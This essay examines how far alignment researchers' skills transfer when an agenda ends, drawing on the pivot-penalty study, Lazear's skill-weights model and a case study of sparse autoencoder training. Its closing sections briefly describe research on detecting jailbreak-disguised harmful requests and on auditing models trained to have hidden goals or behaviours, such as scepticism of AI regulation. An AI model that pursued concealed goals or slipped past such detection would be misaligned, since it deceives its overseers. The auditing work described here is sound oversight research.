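Even comparing papers by the same researcher is unfair if people change subject when their work is going badly. The team therefore used 13,455 retracted papers, because a retraction gives other researchers who were building on the paper a reason to change subject that is unrelated to their own performance.

The researchers followed about 165,000 authors who had cited one of these papers before its retraction, excluding the people who wrote it. For comparison, they took a similar number of authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, matching the groups by how much they had been publishing. They then compared how the two groups changed from the four years before the retraction to the four years after.

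Relative to the comparison group, the affected authors' average pivot size rose by 0.025 and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the roughly 18,500 authors who had cited the retracted paper more than once, pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

This is the study's closest parallel to the closing of an alignment agenda, since in both cases a line of work loses value through no fault of most people in it. The average move was very small, though, and the retraction may have hurt these authors in other ways. Readers may have lost interest in the whole topic, so that even authors who stayed with it were cited less. The team's estimates give some reason to suspect that pivoting did not cause the entire fall in the hit rate. If it did, going from a pivot size of 0 to 1 would reduce the chance of a hit by about 16 percentage points, which is more than the 7.4%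 hit rate of even the lowest-pivot papers in the main study.

The same problem is more obvious in a smaller study of psychologists who had repeatedly cited findings that later failed to replicate. Their pivot size rose by only 0.014, while their hit rate fell by 1.5 points. If pivoting alone had caused that fall, a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. That estimate is very imprecise, but it suggests that a discredited literature damages people's work whether or not they leave it.

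The pandemic instead pulled researchers towards a new subject. Papers on COVID-19 from 2020 had a median pivot size of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers that year. They were too recent for citation counts, so the team judged each one by how often its journal had published hits in the past. COVID papers appeared in better journals than other papers with similar pivots, but larger pivots still went with worse journals among COVID papers. Despite the topic's advantage, the 45% of COVID papers with the largest pivots appeared in worse journals, on average, than papers on other subjects with pivots at or below the median.

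The pattern was less consistent across fields than this suggests. Hill and colleagues found a penalty for COVID papers in only 59.5% of the 111 fields they could examine, compared with 89.5% of 149 fields for other papers from 2020. Fields with few COVID papers give unreliable results, which may explain some of the difference. Distance may also have mattered less because so few people had any expertise in the new disease. The same might be true of a new alignment agenda in its first year or two, before it has specialists.

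Researchers can try to make up for missing knowledge by working with other people. COVID papers had about 1.5 more co-authors than was normal for their fields, and more of those co-authors were new to each other. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors produced papers with more impact, but the penalty persisted in large and small teams, with and without new co-authors.

That finding is consistent with newcomers benefiting from joining specialists, because the team gave each paper with several authors the average of their pivot sizes. If one newcomer with a pivot size of 0.9 writes a paper with three specialists who each score 0.2, the paper's pivot size is below 0.4. If the paper does well, it counts as a success for work close to its authors' earlier research, even though one of them succeeded in a new area.

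### How much of the penalty would apply in alignment

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, obtained one review of the 2024 version. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the study but thought it had paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned measuring distance by journals rather than fields.

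The team found a similar penalty whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition of individual papers is unlikely to explain the penalty. It also remained when they replaced the 40,225 journals with 154 fields, although only 5% of papers had a pivot size above 0.5 on this coarser measure. The objection about benefits is harder to answer with citation counts. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, quote the reviewer asking whether governments and universities should encourage work on "important but remote questions". Such work could be worth doing even if each paper gets fewer citations. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* summarises a *Nature* editorial as calling for more incentives to explore.

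Citations are an especially doubtful measure of value in alignment. A safeguard that prevents sabotage at one AI company may attract few citations, while a popular technique may have little practical use. Hill and colleagues also looked at patents, in which inventors were 43% less likely to cite the highest-pivot papers than the lowest-pivot ones. Investors also put a lower value on patents that were far from the inventor's earlier work. These findings make it less likely that the penalty only reflects academic fashion, but commercial value doesn't measure safety either. Wentworth thinks the field rewards people for choosing easy problems, and if he is right, that is another reason not to rely on hit rates.

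The measure of distance also fits alignment poorly, because much of the important work appears as preprints and the database treats a series of preprints as a single journal. Suppose an interpretability researcher gives 80% of their citations to one preprint series and 20% to an interpretability journal, then moves to debate research and gives 80% to the same series and 20% to a different journal. Their pivot size is only 0.06, even if they never cite the same paper twice.

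Conference papers cause the opposite error. The database counts each year's proceedings as a new journal, so a computer scientist who cites last year's conference and then this year's can appear to have pivoted while working on the same subject. Hill and colleagues suggest this is one reason three small computing fields show no penalty, although the larger ones do. Measuring pivots by field instead of by journal would not solve the problem, since interpretability and debate would probably fall into the same field. Pivot size therefore gives little idea of which alignment agendas are close together.

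We can still roughly estimate the most that researchers would lose by switching agendas. When researchers moved between the 22 broadest fields of science, their average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to 0.7. Hill and colleagues associate this increase with a fall of about 2 percentage points, or roughly 40%, in the chance of a hit in recent years. If we instead use the 4.1-point slope for papers by the same author, from 2005 to 2010, the estimated fall is about 0.8 points. Most moves between alignment agendas are smaller than a move between broad fields of science, so we would expect a smaller fall. The Google DeepMind interpretability team, which chose new problems to suit its strengths, should have lost very little. An experimentalist who took up agent foundations would make a much bigger change.

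The age of the field may also matter. Hill and colleagues think the penalty has grown because knowledge accumulates and each researcher can master a smaller share of it. Most alignment agendas are a few years old, so a newcomer has less to catch up on than in organic chemistry. Benson-Tilsen would reply that the missing understanding isn't in the literature, so having less to read doesn't mean a newcomer can learn the work quickly.

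How long the loss lasts is the most important unknown for someone whose agenda has ended. Hill and colleagues measure pivot size by comparing a paper with only the previous three years of its author's work, so a researcher who stays in the new subject soon appears to be making only small pivots. The results do not show whether that person's fifth paper in the subject is as good as a specialist's. Hill and colleagues leave open whether researchers should give up after a failed pivot or keep building expertise in the new area, and suggest this as a question for future work.

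## Lazear's view: general skills in unusual mixtures

Anyone deciding whether to keep building expertise in a new area also has to ask who else would pay for it. Lazear argues that how much people lose when they change jobs depends largely on the answer. His example is a small Silicon Valley start-up that made tax-planning software for businesses. Its managers needed to know some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Many other employers want each of these skills, but few, if any, want all three in the amounts the start-up needed. A manager who leaves will probably find a job that makes less use of at least one of them, such as programming.

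So a worker can lose a lot by moving even if all of their skills are general. Lazear wanted to explain why, in many studies of earnings, pay rises about as much with years at the current employer as with years of work in general. The rise with years at the current employer is called the tenure effect, and workers lose it when they leave. Becker's theory attributes it to training that is useful at only one firm. But the usual examples of such training are knowing whom to ask for help or where to find the toilets, and Lazear doubts that this is worth as much as everything else people learn at work.

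Other possible explanations are that firms overpay long-serving staff to give everyone a reason to work hard and stay, or that long-serving staff are better at bargaining. Lazear points out that these explanations differ from his in what happens when a senior employee dies unexpectedly. A firm that was overpaying the person saves money, while a firm that relied on the person's unusually well-matched skills is worse off. He also mentions that some economists think earlier studies overestimated the tenure effect, which would leave less to explain.

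### How the model works

Lazear reduces the problem to two skills, A and B. Each employer has a skill weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, which is how much a unit of A adds to pay there. A unit of B adds the rest, 1 − λ. Someone with amounts A and B of the two skills therefore earns

y = λA + (1 − λ)B

The worker learns both skills in a first period, at a cost that depends on how much of each they learn, and earns money from them in a second. While training, they know the weight at their current employer, λ1, and the probability p that they will stay. With probability 1 − p they have to leave, for reasons unrelated to the worker, and get an offer from a random employer.

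The worker chooses A and B to make expected pay, minus the cost of training, as large as possible. At the best choice, learning a little more of either skill costs exactly what it adds to expected pay. If m is the average λ among outside employers, the conditions are

marginal cost of A = pλ1 + (1 − p)m

marginal cost of B = p(1 − λ1) + (1 − p)(1 − m)

The first-order conditions in Lazear's model imply that people train for a compromise between the skill mix their employer wants and the average mix elsewhere. The surer they are of staying, the more they favour their employer's mix.

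Call the chosen amounts A\* and B\*. Someone who moves to an employer with weight λ2 loses

old pay − new pay = (λ1 − λ2)(A\* − B\*)

The loss in pay from changing employers depends on how differently the new employer weights the two skills and on how lopsided the worker's skills have become. A worker who is equally good at both earns the same everywhere, but an employer who mainly wants one skill pays a specialist in that skill more.

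The expected loss grows with p, because people who expect to stay let their skills become more lopsided. It also tends to grow as the old employer's weight moves further from the average, because the worker has spent the first period training for an unusual mix and the next employer will probably want something quite different. In a version with three periods, Lazear shows that specialisation deepens the longer someone stays. A worker who has already kept the job for one period is more likely than a new recruit to be there at the end, and so has more reason to train narrowly.

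The loss also depends on market thickness, meaning how many offers a job-seeker gets and how close the skill mixes of those jobs are to the old job's. Lazear represents a thicker market by giving the worker two random offers instead of one. The worker takes the offer closer to the old mix and so loses less on average. Workers who expect this choice specialise more, but still lose less. Becker's theory gives no reason to expect this, since knowing the personalities at one firm doesn't become more useful when more firms open nearby.

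Market thickness also affects who pays for training. A manager at the start-up would be reluctant to pay for all their own Java lessons, because their next employer might not need Java. The start-up therefore has to pay for some of the training, even though Java looks like a completely general skill. When Lazear published the theory in a journal in 2009, he still gave this as one of its main implications.

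### How large the loss can be

Lazear simulated the model to see whether it could produce tenure effects as large as those in earnings studies. He drew employers' weights, λ, in two ways. In the uniform case, λ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the bimodal case, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With p = 0.9, the average tenure effect was 0.150 in the uniform case and 0.445 in the bimodal case.

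He doesn't say what cost function he used, but a simple one gives almost the same results. Suppose the cost of training is

C = ½(A² + B²)

so that each extra unit of a skill costs more than the last. The marginal cost of A is then just A, and the first-order conditions become A\* = pλ1 + (1 − p)m and B\* = 1 − A\*. It follows that

A\* − B\* = 2p(λ1 − m) + (2m − 1)

To get the expected loss, multiply this by λ1 − m and take the average over all the employers a worker might have started with. If the first employer comes from the same distribution as the others, λ1 − m averages zero, so the last term drops out and leaves

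expected loss = 2p · Var(λ)

where Var(λ), the variance, measures how widely employers' weights are spread. It is 1/12 in the uniform case and 1/4 in the bimodal case.

| p | Uniform, simulated | Uniform, formula | Bimodal, simulated | Bimodal, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.148 | 0.150 |
| 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.300 |
| 0.9 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.445 | 0.450 |

In every simulation, the part of earnings growth that workers kept after moving was about 0.5. So only the bimodal case with p = 0.9 gives a tenure effect nearly as large as the experience effect, which is the result Lazear set out to explain. In that case every employer uses just one of the two skills, unlike the start-up that wanted three at once. When weights vary more evenly, the tenure effect is at most about 30% of the experience effect. The model can explain a substantial loss when workers move,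 but it can explain the largest estimates only if employers differ extremely.

With this cost function, the average gain from leaving is zero at p = 0, though some workers gain and others lose. This suggests a small correction to Lazear, who says that workers with almost no chance of staying gain when they leave because they have trained for the outside market.

### An invented example: a theorist and an engineer

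Suppose A is skill at proving theorems and B is skill at machine learning engineering. One in eight outside employers mainly wants proofs and has λ = 0.9. The other seven in eight mainly want engineering and have λ = 0.1, so the average is 0.2. A theorist and an engineer each expect to keep their job with probability 0.9, and training costs each of them ½(A² + B²). The theorist's current employer has λ1 = 0.9 and the engineer's has λ1 = 0.1. None of these numbers come from real salaries.

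The theorist acquires 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 units of proof skill and 0.17 of engineering. By the same calculation, the engineer acquires 0.11 units of proof skill and 0.89 of engineering.

| | Theorist | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Proof skill | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Engineering skill | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Pay in the old job | 0.764 | 0.812 |
| Average pay after a move, with one offer | 0.302 | 0.734 |
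| Average loss | 0.462 | 0.078 |

The theorist loses about 60% of their pay on average and the engineer about 10%, although they earned similar amounts before and are about equally specialised. Proving theorems is an agenda-bound skill in this example only because few employers want much of it. If seven employers in eight wanted proofs instead, the engineer would be the one to lose 0.462.

Getting more offers greatly reduces the theorist's average loss. The theorist loses nothing with an offer from the one employer in eight that wants proofs, and 0.528 with any other. If the theorist's skills stay as they are and the offers are independent, the average loss with n offers is 0.528 × (7/8)ⁿ, or about 0.27 with five offers and 0.14 with ten. A theorist who knew from the start that ten offers would come would have specialised slightly more, with 0.88 units of proof skill, and would lose about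 0.16 on average.

The theorist could have prepared for a move. If they had expected only a 50% chance of staying, they would have acquired 0.55 units of proof skill and 0.45 of engineering, and would lose an average of 0.07 by moving. But they would have earned 0.54 in the old job instead of 0.764. People who are too optimistic about their agenda's future therefore earn more than those who hedged until the agenda ends, and then lose far more.

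The end of an agenda may be worse than the job loss Lazear had in mind. His worker has to leave one employer while the rest of the market stays the same, but when an agenda loses support, other employers who wanted the same mix of skills may stop hiring at the same time. If the one employer in eight that wants proofs disappears, the theorist loses 0.528 however many offers come in. Even if that employer survives, the theorist's former colleagues will be applying for the same vacancies.

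### Evidence from the wider labour market

Lazear cited some support for this view in 2003. In one study, years in the same occupation mattered about four times as much for pay as years at the same firm. Other studies found that the effect of tenure at a firm disappeared once they took industry and occupation into account. This suggests that most of what people lose when they change jobs is tied to a kind of work, not to a particular employer. But knowledge that is useful only in one occupation would produce the same result, so these findings don't show that the loss occurs because employers weight general skills differently.

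Poletaev and Robinson (2008), in *Human capital specificity*, separated these possibilities using surveys of American workers who had lost their jobs. From official ratings of what thousands of jobs require, they gave each occupation a level of four basic skills, which correspond roughly to general intelligence, fine motor skill, strength and visual skill. Wage losses depended more on whether the new job used a different set of these skills than on whether it was in a different industry or occupation. Western University's policy brief *The Transferability of Skills* (2012) gives average losses for this kind of worker from data up to 2010:

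| New job | Average wage loss |
|---|---|
| Same occupation (about a third of workers) | 5% |
| Different occupation, similar skills | 9% |
| Different occupation, markedly different skills (about a quarter) | 17% |

Workers who change occupations evidently lose much less if the new one uses similar skills, as Lazear would expect. The comparison is fairly good because workers don't control when a plant closes. But they still choose which job offers to accept, and those who end up in very different jobs may already have been harder to employ.

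Part of the 17% also seems to come from demotion. Robinson (2011), in *Occupational Mobility, Occupation Distance and Specific Human Capital*, compared displaced workers with people who changed jobs for any reason. Among those who changed occupation, both groups moved about the same skill distance, but displaced workers typically moved to jobs that required lower levels of skill, while the moves of job changers in general were level or slightly upward. Lazear's model can't represent a demotion, because its weights always add up to one and no employer wants less skill overall than another. Hours of work matter too. The link between distance and lost earnings became considerably stronger when Robinson stopped limiting the sample to people with full-time jobs before and after displacement. He suggests that displaced workers may have trouble finding full-time work similar to their old jobs.

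The four-skill measure is also hard to apply to alignment. Proving theorems and debugging a training run would both count mainly as general intelligence, so a theorist and an engineer might appear to have almost the same skills. Even jobs with the same title differ greatly. Two jobs picked at random from the same occupation are, on average, about half as far apart as two from different occupations.

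*How general is human capital?*, by Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg, uses German data for a test with a measure closer to Lazear's. Gathmann and Schönberg first consider occupations that put different weights on two tasks. They define the distance between two occupations as the difference between their weights, and assume that a worker who moves keeps the remaining fraction of their task-specific skill. If one occupation puts a weight of 0.75 on analytical work and another puts 0.5, the distance is 0.25, so a worker who moves from the first to the second keeps 75% of that skill. They then measured distances across many tasks, using surveys that asked 30,000 employees what they did at work, and followed the wages of more than 100,000 people from 1975 to 2001. They found that bakers and cooks do very similar work, and that the most distant move was from banker to unskilled construction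 worker.

In the study's 2008 draft, displaced workers who found a similar occupation lost 12% of their wages, and those who had to move to a very different one lost almost three times as much. The draft also attributes at least 40% of university graduates' wage growth over ten years to skills tied to particular tasks. The minimum for less educated workers is lower. Evidently, education doesn't make the skills people learn later general, which should concern researchers who expect their degrees to protect them from such losses.

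Evidence also supports Lazear's prediction about who pays for training. German firms spend heavily on apprentices, although economists had assumed that apprentices learn general skills. Geel, Mure and Backes-Gellner (2011), in *Specificity of occupational training and occupational mobility*, measured how unusual each occupation's skill mix was. They found that firms bore higher net costs when training people for occupations with unusual mixes. Workers in those occupations were also less likely to change occupation at any point in their careers.

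An earlier presentation by the same team, *German Apprenticeship Training and the Skill Weights Approach* (Backes-Gellner, Mure and Geel, 2008), indicates roughly how large these effects are. It compared the importance of 23 qualifications in each occupation with their importance across all German jobs. Among 25,973 workers, those whose occupation scored ten points higher on the resulting scale were about two percentage points less likely to change occupation. The result on training costs is less certain because it comes from only 74 observations.

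The presentation also tests the effect of market thickness directly, using a survey from 1998–99. Employers paid a smaller share of training costs where the market for a worker's skills was thicker, on both measures the team tried, and a larger share when the worker's mix of skills was more unusual. Both results fit the theory, but the measure of layoff risk, the closest thing in the data to p, had no clear effect.

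Low mobility is weaker evidence than lower pay, since people may stay in an unusual occupation because it suits them. Shin (2021) describes the same ambiguity in the United States, where workers leave their jobs less often than they used to. Moving may have become harder, or workers may be better matched and have less reason to move. Shin favours the first explanation, because occupations now require more occupation-specific training. If that is right, the average worker's skills have become less portable.

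Later studies describe skill mixes in more detail. Geel and Backes-Gellner (2011), in *Occupational mobility within and between skill clusters*, group occupations that combine skills in similar ways to distinguish moves within a group from moves between groups. Eggenberger, Rinawi and Backes-Gellner (2015), in *Measuring the Specificity of Occupational Training Curricula and Labor Market Flexibility*, take each occupation's skills from its official training curriculum. Alignment has no official curricula, but researchers could identify each agenda's skills from job advertisements or training programme syllabuses.

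These studies support the idea that losses depend on how closely the old and new skill mixes match. But they concern bakers, bankers and factory workers, and the moves they count as distant are much larger than a move from interpretability to evaluations. Lazear expects especially large losses in new industries that combine skills in unusual ways. Alignment research fits that description, but none of these studies covers it.

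### What the model leaves out

Lazear's formula adds up the value of each skill separately, so an hour spent learning engineering is worth the same however little theory a person knows. In research, skills often depend on each other. Someone running debate experiments needs enough theory to recognise a result that would count against the protocol. Without it, better code may achieve very little. A researcher who moves without one necessary skill can therefore lose more than the model implies, but the loss can also be easier to reverse if learning a modest amount of that skill makes the others useful again.

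Workers in the two-period model also can't learn after they move. Suppose the theorist from the example takes an engineering job that pays 0.236 and can then train further at the original cost. Their best plan is to raise their engineering skill from 0.17 to 0.90, which costs 0.39 and brings their pay to 0.893, more than the old job paid. On these assumptions, the lasting cost of the move is mainly the cost of retraining. Lazear also expects losses to be largest at first and to fade over time, and cites evidence that they do.

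According to Western University's brief, decades of research have found very little return to training for most displaced workers, while help with finding a job often has good returns. The brief concludes that helping experienced workers find jobs that use their existing skills may be more cost-effective than retraining them for new occupations. Mathematicians may do better than the average displaced worker because they are used to learning difficult material, but these studies don't show how much better.

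Skills can also become obsolete, losing value at every employer at once, and more job offers are then little help. Lazear's model doesn't cover this case, because in it a skill that loses weight at one employer may still be valuable at another, and any weight that A loses goes to B. *Training, technological changes, and displacement* argues that something similar to obsolescence happened to many older American workers in the 1990s. New technology reduced the value of what they had learned at their firms, so keeping them at their relatively high wages was no longer profitable. These workers suffered larger earnings losses than others who lost their jobs.

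The model also measures everything in pay, which is reasonable for a tax-software company but a poor measure for alignment research. An interpretability researcher who leaves for a bank might earn more while contributing nothing to alignment. By Lazear's measure, that person's skills carried over perfectly. Employers' weights reflect what companies and funders are willing to pay for, and if Benson-Tilsen is right that the most important problems attract too little funding, the market will undervalue the skills they require. Lower pay after a move would then be a poor guide to how useful the person's skills still are.

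### Where the three views disagree

The views differ first on whether a specialised skill breaks down into parts that other agendas use. People who think research skills carry over would say it does, apart from some details that a capable person can learn quickly. Lazear assumes something similar. His model allows for skills that only one employer wants, but he thinks these are a small part of what people know.

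On the view that expertise stays with its subject, the details are the valuable part. Robinson distinguishes fluid skills, which people can apply widely, from crystallised skills, which they have adapted to one use. A salesperson who changes industry can still sell, but no longer knows the product or the customers. An alignment researcher's memory of which ideas have already failed is also crystallised. Only a close look at particular techniques can settle how much of a researcher's skill is crystallised.

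The views also differ on how many employers want a similar mix of skills. If most research skill is common to every agenda, nearly all employers do, and a researcher needs only a few offers to find a good match. If expertise is specific to one agenda, only other employers working on that agenda are close matches. For Lazear, the number depends on the state of the market, so a skill can become more or less portable even if the person who has it does nothing differently.

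Lazear's model treats each employer's weights as fixed, and the view that research skills carry over relies on agendas continuing to need programmers and careful experimenters. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) model a labour market in which AI speeds up some tasks, simplifies others and fully automates others, which also changes the kinds of work people are relatively good at. Such changes could reverse the result of the invented example. If the engineer's own employer raised its weight on proof from 0.1 to 0.5 because AI agents had taken over much of the coding, the engineer's pay would fall from 0.812 to 0.5 without any change of job. This fall is four times the average loss from moving to another employer at the old weights. A theorist who had to take a job there would also earn 0.5, about twice what the same employer would have paid them before.

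## Training sparse autoencoders

Many people have learned to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and written about it, which makes it easier to check whether this specialised skill breaks down into parts that other agendas use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies of SAEs. In 2025 a leading team cut back its SAE research, and later papers show what some of the specialists did next.

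### How the training works

The researcher first runs a language model on a large amount of text and records its activations at one layer. For every token, or word-piece, this gives a list of numbers, h. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the list has 4,096 entries.

An SAE turns h into a much longer list, z, whose entries are called latents. For any one token, nearly all the latents are zero, and the few that are not are called active. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B that *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes have about 65,000 latents, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at once. Each latent has a direction, which is a list as long as h. The SAE rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active latent's direction by the latent's value and adding up the results. In a common design,

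z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + Dz

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and the columns of D are the directions. Training adjusts W, b, c and D, and leaves the language model alone. It tries to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the recorded activations:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses.

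Suppose an activation has only two entries, (2, 1), and the SAE can use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.894, 0.447), all of length 1. It can write the activation as 2 times the horizontal direction plus 1 times the vertical one, so the latents add up to 3. It can also write it as 2.236 times the slanted direction alone. Both versions rebuild the activation exactly, but the second has the lower penalty, so training favours it. For the activation (2, 0), the horizontal direction alone has the lowest penalty. This is why SAEs have many more directions than an activation has entries.

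The directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could double a direction's length and halve the latent's value, which would rebuild the same activation with half the penalty.

In this example, the slanted direction has the lower penalty even if the language model treats the 2 and the 1 as two separate concepts that happened to occur together. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

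Another weakness is that the penalty makes the latents too small. With λ = 0.2, the loss for the slanted direction is lowest when the latent is 2.136 instead of 2.236, because shrinking it this much reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Researchers spent much of 2024 on such problems. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used one part of the SAE to select which latents are active and another to set how large they are. TopK SAEs, including Alibaba's, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each token.

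### What a practitioner learns

Much of the work is handling data. *PolySAE* (2026), which tests a new SAE design, used 500 million tokens for most of its models. At two bytes per number, the activations for that many tokens from one layer of Qwen3-8B would fill about 4 terabytes, and those from all 36 layers would fill nearly 150 terabytes. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to make the SAEs and related tools it released in December 2025. Researchers have to decide what to store, what to recompute, and how to keep expensive processors from sitting idle for lack of data. People who train other large models face the same decisions.

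Practitioners also learn to keep training stable. *Qwen-Scope* reports that some activations were extremely large, most often at the first token of a text, and that the team filtered them out. Because the reconstruction error is squared, an activation 100 times the usual size can count 10,000 times as much. An engineer from another field would understand the problem at once, but might take a while to find out that it comes mostly from first tokens. Knowing this also helps anyone who trains probes on the same activations.

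General training experience can matter more than experience with SAEs. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, reports a learning rate scheduled to rise over 1,000 steps, but only 300 to 400 batches of training. If a step means a batch, training ended before the learning rate reached its planned value. Anyone who trains neural networks would want to check this, even without knowing what an SAE is.

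Other parts of the skill are much more specific to SAEs, such as dealing with dead latents, which are never active. A dead latent contributes nothing to the output, so ordinary training gives it no signal for becoming useful, and a large SAE can waste much of its capacity this way. One remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Alibaba's team gave this term a weight of 1/32 and ended up with very few dead latents. Knowing that this term helps and roughly how to weight it is of little use in debate or agent foundations.

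Setting sparsity is similar. With a penalty, the researcher usually tries several values of λ. In the spatial reasoning study, researchers tried four values between 0.0001 and 0.005 and chose 0.001, which left roughly 220 to 300 of 114,688 latents active in the reported results. With TopK, the researcher chooses k directly, so experience in tuning λ became less useful even to people who still train SAEs. The choice of k matters a great deal. In a test cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which used artificial data with 128 known true directions, TopK recovered 98.4% of the directions with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. In a real language model, nobody knows the true directions, so specialists rely on experience and indirect tests.

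Judging whether a latent means anything is also hard. The usual method is to collect texts on which it is active, ask a language model to describe what they have in common, and test whether the description predicts which new texts will activate the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend including hard negatives, which resemble the described texts but should leave the latent inactive. They also cite a control in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights sometimes got average scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. A researcher who has learned to distrust plausible descriptions can apply that skill to any method that describes a model's activations in words.

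Practitioners also learn to compare SAEs with a simple probe. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly misled the researchers at first, when they wanted SAEs to do better, and that the improvements disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

| Part of the skill | Where else it is useful | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Handling activation data | Other work on model internals, large-scale machine learning | Portable |
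| Stabilising training | Training any neural network | Portable |
| Reviving dead latents | Close relatives of SAEs | Agenda-bound |
| Setting sparsity | Close relatives of SAEs | Agenda-bound |
| Judging what a latent means | Other ways of describing activations | Partly portable |
| Comparing with a simple probe | Any experimental agenda | Portable |

Most of the skills used to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are at least partly portable, which supports the view that research skills carry over. But a good machine learning engineer already has most of the portable ones. Specialists differed largely in their knowledge of sparsity and dead latents, and most of their inventions, such as gated SAEs, were in these areas. Someone with little training in machine learning would therefore gain portable skills by working on SAEs, while an experienced engineer might mainly gain skills specific to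 the agenda.

### The 2025 negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests from a model's activations. Some of the requests were disguised by a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's safety training. The researchers expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses the entire activation.

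The probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another, for a total of 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. Validation used another 1,014 prompts of the same kind. The hardest test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that the probes had not seen in training.

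The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using only the best latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could, and it did well on validation, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

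The team suspected that its SAEs had seen too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. The team also tried resetting some latents at random, in case all of them already represented other concepts, but this made no clear difference to the probes. These fixes drew on the team's most specialised knowledge, but the method still did worse than a technique that a newcomer can learn in days.

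The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On familiar data, these probes scored at most 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the retrained ones. The SAEs had evidently lost some information needed for the task, but the loss was barely detectable on familiar data.

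The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SAEs. While inspecting the latents, the researchers found one that responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which presumably helped the linear probe too. Harmful intent also may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have done badly. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the poor results came from the idea or from their SAEs.

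The team said these results alone would not have made them change course. But other groups had found similar weaknesses when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or to steer them, and clear successes were rare. The team therefore gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment", and guessed that the field had invested too much in it.

When the team announced its wider change of direction in December 2025, it described SAEs as a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for. It said that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for that purpose, and that SAEs had not seemed useful enough to justify the field's investment in them.

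The team also admitted that judging SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity had been a significant tactical error, and thought it would have made much faster progress in 2024 if it had tested them on practical tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor measure of usefulness.

A related measure shows how such scores can mislead. Researchers replace the activations with the SAE's version and see how much worse the language model becomes at predicting the next token. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives the formula for the share of the model's performance that survives:

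loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Here "loss with zeros" is the prediction loss after replacing the layer's activations with zeros. Zeros do so much damage that an SAE can make the model noticeably worse and still score well. For example, if the normal loss is 3, the loss with zeros is 11 and the loss with the SAE is 3.4, the SAE recovers 95% even though it raises the loss by 0.4.

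The specialists' research taste therefore also lost value in 2025. Knowing which changes would improve reconstruction at a given sparsity was useful only while people thought this was the right goal, so it would have become much less useful even to someone who kept training SAEs.

### Where SAEs helped, and who still trains them

The best-known success is an experiment at Anthropic, which Nanda described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most teams succeeded, and the winning team could use SAEs. Its only member in New York finished before the members on the Pacific coast had started work. The Pacific coast members then formed a separate team and did less well, which suggests that the result depended on who used the tools as well as on the tools.

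Nanda's team later noted that the searchers had received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Some solutions were essentially elaborate searches of that data, an approach that might not work on a model whose goal nobody had planted.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave the agent 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each set of tools. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could also use an SAE, which pointed it towards AI policy. Several other tools did better on that model, with 14 or 15 successes.

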